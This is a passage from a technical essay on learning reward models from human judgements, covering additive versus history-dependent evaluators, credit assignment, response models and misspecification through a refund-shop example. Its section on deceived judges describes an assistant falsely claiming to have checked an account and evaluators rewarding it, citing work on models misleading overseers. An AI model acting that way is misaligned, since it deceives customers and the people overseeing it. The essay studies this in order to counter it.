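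The theory has changed less than the practice. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, still assume that a history's score is the sum of its steps' scores, which they describe as a commonly used assumption. They study the case where someone may have deliberately reversed some of the judges' answers. A reversed answer does the most damage where the evaluator has little other evidence, so their method gives less weight to unfamiliar kinds of comparisons.

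### Why adding up step scores fails

Suppose a strict manager rates asking and then paying at 0.9, and paying and then asking at 0.2. The simplest evaluator has one fixed score for each action and adds them up:

- Ask first: r_lookup + r_ask + r_pay + r_close
- Pay first: r_lookup + r_pay + r_ask + r_close

The totals are equal whatever the four numbers are. If the shop fits the evaluator to the manager's ratings, the best it can do is give both histories 0.55, which is off by 0.35 each time. If the shop fits it to choices, the predicted chance stays at 50% even after a thousand managers all prefer the history in which the assistant asks first. More judgements can't help, because the evaluator can't score the two histories differently.

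Ni and Lai's version of the sum can give an action a different score at each step. Paying at step 3 could then be worth more than paying at step 2, which would put the two lamp histories in the right order. But an assistant that looked up the account twice and then paid, without asking anything, would also pay at step 3 and get the same credit for it.

Sums are still attractive because they have few numbers to learn. The simple evaluator for the shop has four, while a table with a separate score for every sequence of four actions would have 256. A sum also gives the agent a reward at each step, which most reinforcement learning methods use.

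### Adding a memory variable

One repair keeps the sum but lets each step's score depend on a memory variable. Let m be 0 until the assistant asks the customer about the fault and 1 from then on. These scores reproduce the manager's ratings:

| Action | Score when m = 0 | Score when m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the account | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ask the customer | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pay a refund | −0.1 | 0.6 |
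| Close the case | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Asking first now totals 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.9, and paying first totals 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

Someone still has to know what to remember. With this table, an assistant that asks once and then pays nine times collects 0.6 for every payment, so the shop needs a second variable for whether the assistant has already paid. And if the account holds a courier's report of a smashed lamp, m should already be 1 before the assistant asks. Both corrections are easy to make, but somebody has to think of them first, as with written rules.

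Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, had the evaluator learn what to remember. "Non-Markovian" means that a step's reward may depend on what happened before it. In their model, the score of a history is

f(h) = Σ r(s_t, a_t, m_t), where m_t = δ(m_(t−1), s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the action, and δ is a rule for updating the memory. Training fits r, δ and the starting memory together, using only a total score for each history. The network, an LSTM, reads the steps in order and carries a short list of numbers from each step to the next.

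One of their five simulated tasks closely resembles the refund problem. An agent earns a reward for entering a treasure zone only if it has already picked up a key in another zone. The evaluator receives the agent's position but not whether it has the key. On new histories, the additive evaluator's average squared error in predicting the total score was 7.76, while the three LSTM versions had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. The researchers limited the memory to two numbers so that they could plot it. In their best design, the points for having the key and for not having it formed separate groups, so a person could see what the evaluator had learned to store in its memory.

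An agent trained on such scores also needs the memory, because if its reward depends on having the key, it must be able to tell whether it has it. Early and colleagues therefore gave the agent the learned memory as an extra input. Agents trained on their best evaluator came closest in performance to agents that had the true reward and the true hidden information, and outperformed them on two tasks.

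In these experiments, a program computed the labels from the true reward instead of people judging the histories, so the hidden information always followed a tidy rule. The researchers did test the evaluators on bad data by swapping labels between histories. On almost every measure, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before their best design predicted as badly as the additive evaluator did with clean labels.

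*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses a finite automaton as the memory. A finite automaton is a list of stages with rules for moving between them, and the shop's might have the stages "not asked", "asked", "paid" and "closed". The automaton also replaces the judge. Given two histories, the program picks the one that completed more subgoals in the right order, giving a little weight to the distance to the next subgoal. The method then learns a reward from these choices, so nobody has to decide how many points each stage is worth. This is useful when the right order is known, but a person has to write the automaton. The resulting evaluator therefore predicts whether a history follows that specification, and it predicts people's judgements only as far as the specification is right.

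### Reading the whole sequence

The other fix is to stop requiring the score to be a sum, and have the evaluator take the complete history as input and output one number. The reward models behind chat assistants work this way. Such an evaluator can give the lamp histories 0.9 and 0.2, and nobody has to decide in advance what it should keep in memory.

Kim and colleagues built something between the two. Their evaluator computes

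f(h) = Σ w_t · r_t

where r_t is a step score that depends on everything up to step t, and w_t is a weight that depends on the whole clip, including what comes later. They wanted the weights because people judging a video respond strongly to a few striking moments. The ordinary additive evaluator is the special case in which r_t ignores the past and every weight is equal. The score goes into the same Bradley-Terry loss as before.

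They compared their evaluator with an additive one and an LSTM, all trained on the same human choices. Most tasks needed between 100 and 1,000 comparisons. The averages for the three groups of tasks follow, given as scores relative to an expert for the first two groups and as success rates for the third.

| Agent trained on | Robot walking through a maze | Robot hopping or walking | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
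| The task's real reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |
| Additive evaluator | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| LSTM evaluator | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Kim and colleagues' evaluator | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |

The advantage is largest in the maze, where the value of a movement depends on which way the robot is heading, and small for the robot arm. The LSTM evaluator could also use the past, yet it did worse than the additive evaluator with the robot arm and in the larger mazes. So an evaluator that can represent the order of events may still fail to learn it from a few hundred comparisons. The judges were the researchers, who knew the tasks well, so hired judges' answers would probably be noisier.

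The researchers also trained a one-legged robot to do two backflips in each jump, using 300 comparisons. The robot failed to learn this with an additive evaluator. A double backflip requires the evaluator to count rotations, while the single backflip in the 2017 experiment needs no memory of earlier ones.

They repeated the tests with choices made by a program that added up the task's rewards. The additive and LSTM evaluators did much better on these than on choices made by people. People and the program also disagreed about many pairs, because the program ignored things like which way the robot was moving. This is a reason for caution about results that rely on simulated judges, including those of Early and colleagues.

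When Kim and colleagues trained agents, they used the step scores r_t as rewards and left out the weights. The agents therefore maximised something slightly different from the score fitted to people's choices. An evaluator that gives only one number for the whole history avoids this mismatch, but gives the agent no reward until the end.

### Which step earned the verdict

Suppose the manager gives a ten-step history a score of 0.2. The assistant may have made one bad payment and taken nine good steps, or it may have been slightly rude throughout. Working out how much each step contributed to the score is a problem researchers call credit assignment.

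Asking the manager to score every step would solve it, but people may refuse such tedious work. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) point this out in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, and warn that someone asked too many questions may lose patience and become more negative about everything.

Their alternative is to compare histories that contain different steps. If a history with one question and one payment scores 0.7, and a history with two questions and one payment scores 0.6, then a question is worth −0.1 and a payment 0.8. With many histories and noisy scores, the same reasoning becomes a least-squares fit, which finds the step scores whose totals come closest to the verdicts:

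r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹ DᵀV

Each row of D counts how often each combination of situation and action occurred in one history, V lists the verdicts, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The method needs varied histories. If every history contains exactly one question and one payment, the verdicts provide evidence of what the two are worth together but not of what each is worth separately.

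An agent that learns while it works can create the variety itself. Efroni and colleagues designed one that favours actions whose value is still uncertain, and they bounded its regret, the total score it loses compared with the best possible policy. The bound grows with the square root of the number of histories K, so the bound on average loss per history shrinks in proportion to 1/√K and halves when K quadruples. The version with the best guarantee takes too long to compute, so a more practical one draws a random set of plausible step scores, acts as if they were true, and updates them after the verdict.

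All this assumes that the verdict is a sum of step scores plus noise. That assumption holds for the shop only if the situation includes the memory variable, and each added variable multiplies the number of situations to learn about.

Evaluators that do not add up step scores can predict verdicts well and still assign credit to individual steps badly. In the key task of Early and colleagues, the LSTM version that predicted total scores best produced no step scores, so the researchers used the change in its predicted total after each step as that step's score. The squared error of these step scores was 0.010, about the same as the additive evaluator's 0.011, although the LSTM's predictions of the total were more than 20 times as accurate. An LSTM version trained to produce step scores and add them up had an error of 0.001.

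### When a verdict on the whole is nearly enough

It seems obvious that a score for every step should be far more informative than one score for the whole history. Jia and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, it isn't. They start from a fixed set of judged histories and fit step scores by least squares. For any policy the designers might then consider, the error in its estimated average score is at most

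constant · H^(3/2) · √(C · ln(N/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps in a history, n is the number of judged histories, N is the number of candidate evaluators, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a given action in a given situation and how often that happened in the judged histories.

Earlier analyses mostly used a much larger ratio, which compares whole histories. Suppose the judged histories come from an assistant that chooses at random among four actions at each of ten steps, and the new policy follows one fixed plan. The random assistant completes the plan once in 1,048,576 attempts on average, so the ratio for whole histories is 1,048,576. But it takes the planned action a quarter of the time at each step, so C is 4 if the situation is just the step number.

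The difficulty in the proof is that errors can cancel. An evaluator might score the first half of a history 0.3 too high and the second half 0.3 too low, and still get the total right. But many histories pass through the same situation in the middle, and their first and second halves occur in many combinations. If the errors differ among the first halves or among the second halves, they won't cancel in some combinations, and the evaluator will fit the verdicts poorly. If every first half is scored 0.3 too high and every second half 0.3 too low, the errors are harmless because they also cancel in new histories.

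The theorem has several conditions:

- The verdict is the sum of the step scores.
- The judged histories include every situation and action that the new policy will use, reasonably often.
- The true step scores are among the candidates that the evaluator can represent.
- What happens next depends only on the current situation and action.

"Nearly as informative" also allows for factors that grow with the length of the history. Because of the H^(3/2) factor, the bound can require eight times as many judged histories when the histories are twice as long.

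The choice between the two repairs affects the second condition. If the situation includes the memory variable and the new policy asks the customer at step 1, C rises from 4 to 16, because the random assistant has asked by step 2 only a quarter of the time and then takes the planned action a quarter of the time. If the situation is the entire history, as it is for a language model, C rises to 1,048,576 and the advantage disappears. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models. A small memory can capture the order of events and keep most of the guarantee, but an evaluator that reads everything has to rely on similarities between histories, which the theorem doesn't measure.

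Jia and colleagues also prove a version for choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. Its bound includes a factor of e^(2V), where V is the range of possible scores. This factor is 16 for a range of 1.39 and about 22,000 for a range of 5. It grows with the range because every judge picks a history that is much better than the other, so their answers provide very little information about how much better it is.

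The theorem doesn't cover a learner that must gather its own histories. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied that case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. They found an efficient method for many problems, but it has to fit the evaluator and plan the exploration together. A learner that fits the evaluator first and then uses it to explore can get stuck and never see the histories that would correct it. They also constructed a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of unknown parameters, d, when the learner gets one score per history, but only as d² when it gets a score for each step.

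In practice, step-by-step labels have sometimes worked better. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reviews an experiment by Lightman and colleagues in which people checked every step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems. An evaluator trained on their answers improved performance by about 8% compared with one trained on automatic checks of the final answer. Jia and colleagues suspect such gaps come from weak algorithms. But in mathematics a solution can reach the right answer through a mistake, which only someone checking the steps would catch. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes the score for the whole is the sum of the scores for the steps.

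### Training on checked outcomes

The automatic checks in that experiment provide a different kind of training data, which has become common for tasks with a right answer. A program labels each history by whether it ended in success, and nobody judges how good the history was. The labels are consistent, and the program can produce millions of them at little expense.

An evaluator trained on final answers can also help assign credit to individual steps. According to *AutoPSV* (2024), such an evaluator can estimate the chance that an unfinished solution will end correctly. If this estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.4 after a step, that step probably contains an error. The method uses such falls to label steps without human judgements, then trains a second evaluator on the labels.

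It matters that each step is credited with the change in the chance of success. Suppose the chance runs 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 in one history and 0.5, 0.5, 1.0 in another. Adding up the chances puts the first history ahead, by 2.4 to 2.0, although the second ended better. If both started from the same chance, adding up the changes puts the second ahead. Jia and colleagues prove a general version of this. They reward each action by how much it improves the expected result over what some fixed policy would have achieved from the same situation, and show that this leads to the same best policy as the original reward. Rewarding the expected result itself can lead to a worse policy.

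*Seer* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained an evaluator of this kind for agents that search the web to answer questions. A history that ends in a correct answer gets a label of 1 at its end, and earlier points get γ^k, where k is the number of steps remaining and γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, the label is 0.9 one step before the end and 0.81 two steps before. A history that ends in a wrong answer gets 0 throughout, even if its early steps were good. To reduce this unfairness, *Seer* restarted agents from the middle of existing histories and collected several endings for the same beginning, so that a good beginning gets credit from the endings that succeed.

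Managers could hardly supply that much data, since they would have to judge every new ending. But an evaluator trained on outcomes has the same weakness as any score based only on how a case ended. If the shop counted a refund as successful whenever it turned out to owe the money, both lamp histories would be labelled 1. If most customers who complain do have a broken lamp, the evaluator would then learn that paying before asking is fine, even though its input includes the whole history.

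## Whether designers need a model of human behaviour

The Bradley-Terry formula contains an assumption about people, namely that a judge's chance of preferring one history to another depends only on how much more the judge values it. An assumption about how a judge's values produce the judge's answers is called a response model. Whether designers can do without one is disputed, partly because "needing a model of human behaviour" can mean three different things:

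- Designers must understand how people work inside.
- The system must be able to predict what people will say or do.
- Designers must assume how people's answers relate to their values.

Suppose a manager rates the pay-first history 0.4. Designers would have to explain which thoughts and memories produced the rating to understand it, but a system only has to output a number close to 0.4 to predict it. Anyone who uses the rating has to decide what it is evidence of, which could be a low opinion of paying first, a misread transcript or a bad mood.

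Hibbard denies that designers need to understand people, but his design relies completely on prediction, since models of people rate the possible futures. The design also treats the average of a modelled person's answers as what that person values. This is a response model, although he doesn't call it that, and it is right only if the person's errors cancel out.

The real disagreement is therefore over the response model.

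### Why an assumption seems unavoidable

Judges supply answers, and designers want values. The usual way to get from one to the other is Bayes's rule:

P(values | answers) is proportional to P(answers | values) × P(values)

The term P(answers | values) is the response model. Without it, the answers have no bearing on the values.

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, write these assumptions out in full. Their method learns one reward function from comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and stops, and each kind of feedback has its own formula. A stop is when a supervisor interrupts the agent. The chance of a stop at step τ, if the supervisor hasn't already intervened, is

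1 − e^(−λ · L), where L = Σ ρ^(τ−t) · Δ_t

Δ_t is how much worse the action at step t was than the best one available. The sum L runs over the steps so far, ρ reduces the weight of older errors, and λ is how unforgiving the supervisor is.

Suppose a manager watches the refund assistant live. The payment at step 2 was 0.5 worse than the best action, and nothing else was wrong. With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the manager stops the assistant at step 2 with probability 39%. If the manager doesn't stop it then, they stop it at step 3 with probability 22%. The probabilities are the same if λ is 2 and the payment was 0.25 worse. Designers can't tell from the stops alone whether a patient manager saw a serious error or an impatient one saw a small error. Baur and colleagues' method accepts any formula that can be written down, so designers can easily change their assumption about the manager's behaviour,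 but they still have to make one.

### The same behaviour from three different people

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone can't reveal values. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's values and the planner p is whatever turns those values into actions, including all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

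Suppose the shop's records show that a manager always asks before paying. At least three people would behave this way.

| Person | Value of asking first | Value of paying first | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks whatever is worth most |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks whatever is worth least |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Always asks first, regardless of value |

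An assistant would ask first if it served the rational manager's values, pay first if it served the anti-rational manager's, and have no reason to do either if it served the creature of habit. More records can't settle which account of the manager is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof holds even if the observer can already predict the person's behaviour perfectly.

Staying uncertain doesn't help much either. If the rational and anti-rational managers are equally likely, the average value of every action is zero. *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a 2018 forum post, argues more generally that even after a system has learned everything it can, it still has to average over the remaining possibilities and maximise the result.

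Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair (p, R). Reversing both the planner and the values adds almost nothing to the program, so the anti-rational person is about as simple as the rational one. The creature of habit is among the simplest, because its description is little more than a list of what it does. A realistic description would be longer because it has to record how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the wrong description. This last step is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments. The whole result also assumes a reasonable choice of programming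 language.

One objection is that nobody is anti-rational. A commenter on the 2018 post doubted that a business that maximises profit really differs from one that tries to minimise it but does the opposite of what it intends. The two behave identically, but the difference appears when a capable assistant adopts the inferred values and pursues them with its own, better planning.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge what others want all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share some assumptions not learned from observation alone. For example, the assumption that people choose what they value more often than what they don't is enough to rule out the anti-rational manager, but it doesn't determine which of the manager's ordinary choices were mistakes.

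The same ambiguity affects judgements. The Bradley-Terry formula often includes a number β for the judge's consistency:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (u(A) − u(B))))

Reversing the signs of both β and u leaves every prediction unchanged, so anyone who makes β positive is assuming that judges don't systematically pick the history they value less.

Believing what people say is also a response model. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, a reader suggested first asking people how they want to live while they work out their values, and learning the rest later. The reply was that this treats everything people do as possibly mistaken, except what they say about how they want to live. The reader agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wants to live, too.

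### Whether a system can learn people's mistakes

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiment with robots and Atari games, made a related argument two years earlier in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He wrote that even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, nobody knew how to work out a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. A perfectly accurate model of a person can only imitate that person. To do better than the person, a system needs a model of their mistakes so that it knows which parts of their behaviour to discard.

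In the shop, managers sometimes refuse a refund because they didn't open the courier's damage report, and sometimes refund small sums without asking questions to keep the queue moving. An assistant should probably correct the first habit and keep the second. Both are equally predictable, so predicting them more accurately doesn't help the assistant decide which to correct.

Christiano thought simple models of human error were good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but not for running a company or designing a city. He expected a full account of people's mistakes to be as hard to write as a complete model of their behaviour.

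Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn the mistakes instead. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Half also had random noise in their choices. Each method inferred the squares' values from 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers then planned the best route using the inferred values and measured how much true reward it earned.

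| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the demonstrator is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks whose rewards are known | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the mistakes worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only with extra information. The successful methods either were given the rewards in 7,000 of the demonstrations or started from the assumption that people are close to optimal. The last method, which had neither, predicted 72.4% of an optimal demonstrator's actions in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the method that started from an optimal planner. Yet the values it inferred were almost worthless, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's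 argument.

Shah and colleagues were less enthusiastic about learning biases than the table might suggest. They replaced the neural network, which could only approximate planning, with an exact planner built to model an optimal demonstrator. The values inferred this way scored 98.1% for that demonstrator. For every noise-free demonstrator, they scored higher than those from either successful learning method. Shah and colleagues concluded that approximating the planner reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it. But the exact planner scored only 8.7% when the demonstrator was noisily rational, so its advantage depended on choosing the right kind of demonstrator to model. All the demonstrators were simulated, and each used the same planner in every grid, whereas a manager may have different biases about refunds and about staff.

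Bias can even be useful evidence if the designer knows which bias it is. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the designer can't tell from the move which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

### Predicting a verdict instead of inferring values

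A designer can avoid much of this difficulty by defining the target as the verdict the manager would give under stated conditions, rather than trying to infer what the manager values. For example, the manager might have 20 minutes, the full action log and the shop's policy. The evaluator then only has to predict that verdict, and the designer can test it by giving real managers the same conditions and comparing their verdicts with its predictions.

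The three people in the table above are no longer a problem, because the evaluator doesn't need to tell them apart if they would give the same verdicts. The assistant can also go beyond imitating managers by searching through many histories for one that managers would rate highly, even if none of them would have thought of it.

The drawback is that the evaluator copies the judges' errors. Suppose the courier's report is on the second page of the log and most managers read only the first. They mark the assistant down for paying without asking. An evaluator that predicts their verdicts perfectly will do the same and so meet its target, even though the managers would be annoyed to learn what they had missed.

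The designer could change the conditions so that managers must open both pages. This means deciding that overlooking the second page is a mistake, and that decision is a small response model in plain language. The designer therefore still needs assumptions about mistakes, but only about those that somebody has noticed and can prevent. That seems a good trade-off for a shop. It is less attractive when nobody yet knows how judges go wrong, or when nobody can create the stated conditions, such as knowing every consequence of a decision.

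### An unreliable judge and a deceived judge

Some errors in the response model do much less harm than others. If a judge prefers history A to history B eight times out of ten, the difference in value is ln(4) / β, which is the earlier 1.39 if β is 1 and 2.77 if β is 0.5. If a single β applies to all the data, choosing the wrong value for it multiplies every difference by the same factor and leaves the histories in the same order.

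The size of the difference matters once the designer combines the score with something else. If asking a question leads to A and a written rule subtracts 2 points for the delay, A loses when the difference is 1.39 and wins when it is 2.77. The size also matters when the designer averages the scores of two judges. Suppose one manager prefers asking first eight times out of ten, and another prefers paying first just as often. If both have a β of 1, their differences cancel, but if the second manager's β is 0.5, paying first has the higher average score by 0.69.

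Suppose the assistant writes "I've checked your account and a refund is due" without opening the account. In another history it does check, finds that the customer has already been refunded, and politely refuses to pay twice. Managers who see only the messages prefer the false one nine times out of ten. With β at 1, the evaluator learns a difference of ln 9, or 2.20, in favour of the false message. If the managers would have preferred the honest history after seeing the log, this difference has the wrong sign, and choosing another positive β would change only its size.

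*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which language models misled people into overrating answers and programs that they had limited time or skill to check.

### Modelling what judges believe

Lang and Forré's remedy is to treat a judgement as being about what the judge believed had happened. When a judge approves of the robot that only seemed to grasp an object, the system should learn that grasping the object is good.

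They describe each history by its features and assume that the judge's score adds up the value of each feature the judge thinks is present. Suppose managers rate three histories:

| History | Believed the assistant checked | Assistant did check | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the account, then pays | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |
| Pays without claiming to have checked | No | No | 0.4 |
| Falsely claims to have checked, then pays | Yes | No | 0.9 |

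The first two ratings imply that paying is worth 0.4 and checking is worth 0.5. The history with the false claim contains only a payment, so its value is 0.4. An evaluator trained directly on the ratings would rate it 0.9.

This works because managers believed in the check in one case and not in another. If they had believed in it every time, the ratings would show only that checking and paying are together worth 0.9. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the judges' beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

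This condition is hard to meet for deception. Suppose lying to the customer is a third feature. If managers never notice a lie, they never believe this feature is present, so their ratings contain no evidence of how bad they think lying is. The calculation above removes the credit for the check that never happened but subtracts nothing for the lie. To learn how much to subtract, the shop would have to show managers some lies openly.

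The method also requires designers to know what judges believe. In 2024, Lang and colleagues had treated a belief as a set of probabilities over entire sequences of events, which Lang and Forré consider unrealistic. They replaced the sequences with features and proved that designers don't need an exact model of the judges' beliefs. A broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the exact one allows and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one with large language models, but they haven't tested this.

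For most refund cases, showing managers the log would be easier than modelling their false beliefs. A belief model would be more useful for work that judges can't check even with all the evidence, such as a long mathematical proof.

### How much a wrong model matters

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which errors in the response model are harmless when a system infers values from unlimited observations of behaviour. The usual model assumes that people take better actions more often, and β sets how consistently they do so. Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong β leaves the ranking of all policies correct, but every other kind of error can change it.

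The model of human behaviour can be less accurate if designers only need to identify the best policy. A person can then depart from the model in almost any way, as long as the action they take most often in each situation is the best one. A manager who makes random mistakes can meet this condition, but one who regularly falls for false messages does not.

Errors about how much people discount the future are more serious. Suppose a manager can give a refund worth 0.2 now or arrange a repair that will be worth 1 in three steps. If the manager halves the value of anything for each step of delay, the repair is worth 0.125 today, so the manager chooses the refund. A designer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 per step would value the repair at 0.729 and conclude that the refund is worth even more. An assistant that also discounts by 0.9 would then give refunds, though it would arrange repairs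 if it knew the manager's true values. Skalse and Abate proved that nearly all natural response models are vulnerable to errors about discounting and to errors about how people's actions affect the world.

Their standard is strict, because the inferred values must give exactly the right ranking or exactly the right best policies. They expect a nearly correct discount to give nearly correct results, but did not analyse this.

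Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examined how fast the inferred values get worse as the model does. They measured the model's error by its divergence from the person's real choices. For a choice between two options this is

a · ln(a/m) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − m))

where a is the actual chance that the person picks the first option and m is the chance according to the model. If a manager picks A 80% of the time and the model predicts 70%, the divergence is 0.026.

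They first proved that when actions can vary continuously, as with steering a car, a model of human behaviour can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead to a very large error in the inferred values. Their example uses an imaginary person who departs from the model only at the precise actions in the record, which a real person is unlikely to do.

Their second theorem rules out such cases and gives a bound:

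average squared error in the values ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

Here c measures how sharply the observed actions favour one set of values over others. If c is 1 and the average divergence is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.04. Halving the divergence halves this bound. The theorem assumes that people respond to values in a regular way. For example, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Hong and colleagues think many natural biases satisfy this condition, but they found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

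The researchers tested the theory with simulated short-sightedness and overconfidence, then with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. They trained a program to imitate the players and inferred the pad's position from the program's play. The error in the inferred position was smaller when the assumed model of human behaviour was closer to this program. This is encouraging, but the unknown "value" was a single number, the pad's position, and the inference used a program that imitated the pooled players instead of the players themselves.

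Neither study tested comparisons of histories, but the measure of divergence is still useful for them. If deceived managers prefer the false message 90% of the time, but a model that treats them as knowing the truth predicts 10%, the divergence is 1.76, which is 68 times that of the 80% and 70% example. Hong and colleagues' reassurance about small errors therefore doesn't apply to this error.

### Whether judges compare results or decisions

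The usual response model for clips assumes that judges compare the total reward in each one. Knox and colleagues suggested in 2022 that people might compare regret instead, which is how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available:

regret = Σ (value of the best action − value of the action taken)

Suppose one clip shows an easy case in which a slow and rude assistant achieved a total of 0.6 out of a possible 1.0. Another shows an assistant achieving the best possible total, 0.3, for a customer whose records the shop has lost. A judge who compares totals prefers the first clip, while one who compares regret prefers the second, because its regret is 0 and the first clip's is 0.4.

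If managers judge by regret but the designer assumes they judge by totals, the evaluator will learn that lost records are worth more than easy refunds. An assistant trained on that evaluator might steer customers towards the difficult cases.

Comparing complete histories that start from the same situation is safer. If luck plays no part, regret is the best possible total minus the actual one, so both kinds of judge prefer the same history. If luck does play a part, the judges can still differ, because only a manager who compares totals would forgive the pay-first assistant because the lamp turned out to be broken.

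Designers could also train judges to answer the way their model assumes, for example by telling them to ignore how difficult the case was. This may make the answers easier to interpret. But if managers care about good conduct in hopeless cases, telling them to compare only results prevents them from expressing that.

### Judges who differ in ways the data don't record

Most evaluators pool everyone's answers as if they came from one judge. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied in 2023 what happens when the judges differ in ways that the data don't record. Suppose 60% of the shop's managers care mainly about speed and 40% about care, and they compare three histories:

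- Speed: paying at once is best, then asking one question and paying, then asking five questions and paying.
- Care: asking one question is best, then asking five, then paying at once.

If the evaluator learns only from comparisons between paying at once and asking one question, it scores paying at once higher, because 60% of managers prefer it. If the shop collects equal numbers of all three comparisons, asking one question scores highest because it wins the most comparisons overall. It beats asking five questions every time and paying at once 40% of the time.

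Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these answers gives asking one question a score 0.31 higher than paying at once. This predicts that 58% of managers prefer asking one question, but only 40% do. When every pair of histories is compared equally often, the formula ranks histories by their total wins, which is equivalent to a Borda count.

The result may be a sensible compromise, since asking one question is nobody's last choice. But no manager chose this way of compromising, and the outcome depends on whether somebody happened to include a history with five questions. The same thing can happen with a single manager who wants speed on Saturdays and care on Mondays, if the data don't record the day.

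### Checking the assumptions

Judges' false beliefs about what happened are the most urgent thing to check, because they can reverse the evaluator's preferences and more data won't reveal the reversal. The shop could have managers judge 50 pairs from the messages alone, then show them the logs and count how many verdicts they reverse. It could also plant false success messages in histories where the designers know what happened. Like the tasks with known rewards that Shah and colleagues used, these cases show how judges' answers go wrong. An evaluator that has learned the managers' mistakes will predict their verdicts well, so ordinary tests of prediction can't show this.

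Hidden differences are easier to find, because they often cause visible prediction errors. Suppose 100 managers compare paying at once with asking one question, and 40 prefer asking, but the evaluator predicted 58. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The shop can then fit a separate evaluator for each manager or group and decide openly how to combine them.

The shop can test whether managers compare results or decisions by showing them pairs like the easy refund and the lost records, for which the two response models predict opposite choices. If it can't tell which they compare, it can ask them to compare only complete histories that start from the same situation.

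Consistency matters least when the shop uses one evaluator only to rank histories, and more when it adds up several managers' scores or subtracts written penalties. Repeating a comparison shows how often a manager changes their mind, but not whether the manager is careless or has only a weak preference. Comparing pairs of histories that differ only by a known sum of money would help, because the shop could then convert each manager's scores into euros, provided that the managers value its money equally.

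*Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests another check, which is to assume that people's words and actions should mostly imply the same values, and to have rules for when they conflict. The shop could apply this to ratings. If managers say that lying to customers is unacceptable but the evaluator scores a history containing a lie at 0.9, the designers should find out whether the managers noticed the lie before training an assistant on that score.

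## Testing the evaluator on histories nobody has judged

The shop now has an evaluator that fits its managers' judgements, but the managers have seen almost none of the histories it will score. An evaluator generalises if its scores for histories the managers haven't seen match the judgements they would have made.

### Five kinds of new history

How hard this is depends on how the new histories differ from the judged ones. The following list runs roughly from easy to hard:

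- Same policy: managers judged 200 of this month's cases, and the evaluator scores the rest.
- Better policy: the shop trains the assistant, which starts handling complaints in ways the old version rarely did.
- Longer histories: managers judged cases of four steps, and a dispute over a damaged sofa takes forty.
- New situations: the shop starts selling fridges, which customers can't post back.
- New judges: another branch adopts the evaluator, and its managers care less about delays.

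Good results on one of these are weak evidence about the next, because each change can break a pattern that held in the old data. Suppose the old assistant apologised only after it had checked the account. An evaluator that rewards apologies would then predict the managers' verdicts just as accurately as one that rewards checks. More histories from the same assistant can't distinguish the two evaluators, but histories from a new version that apologises without checking will.

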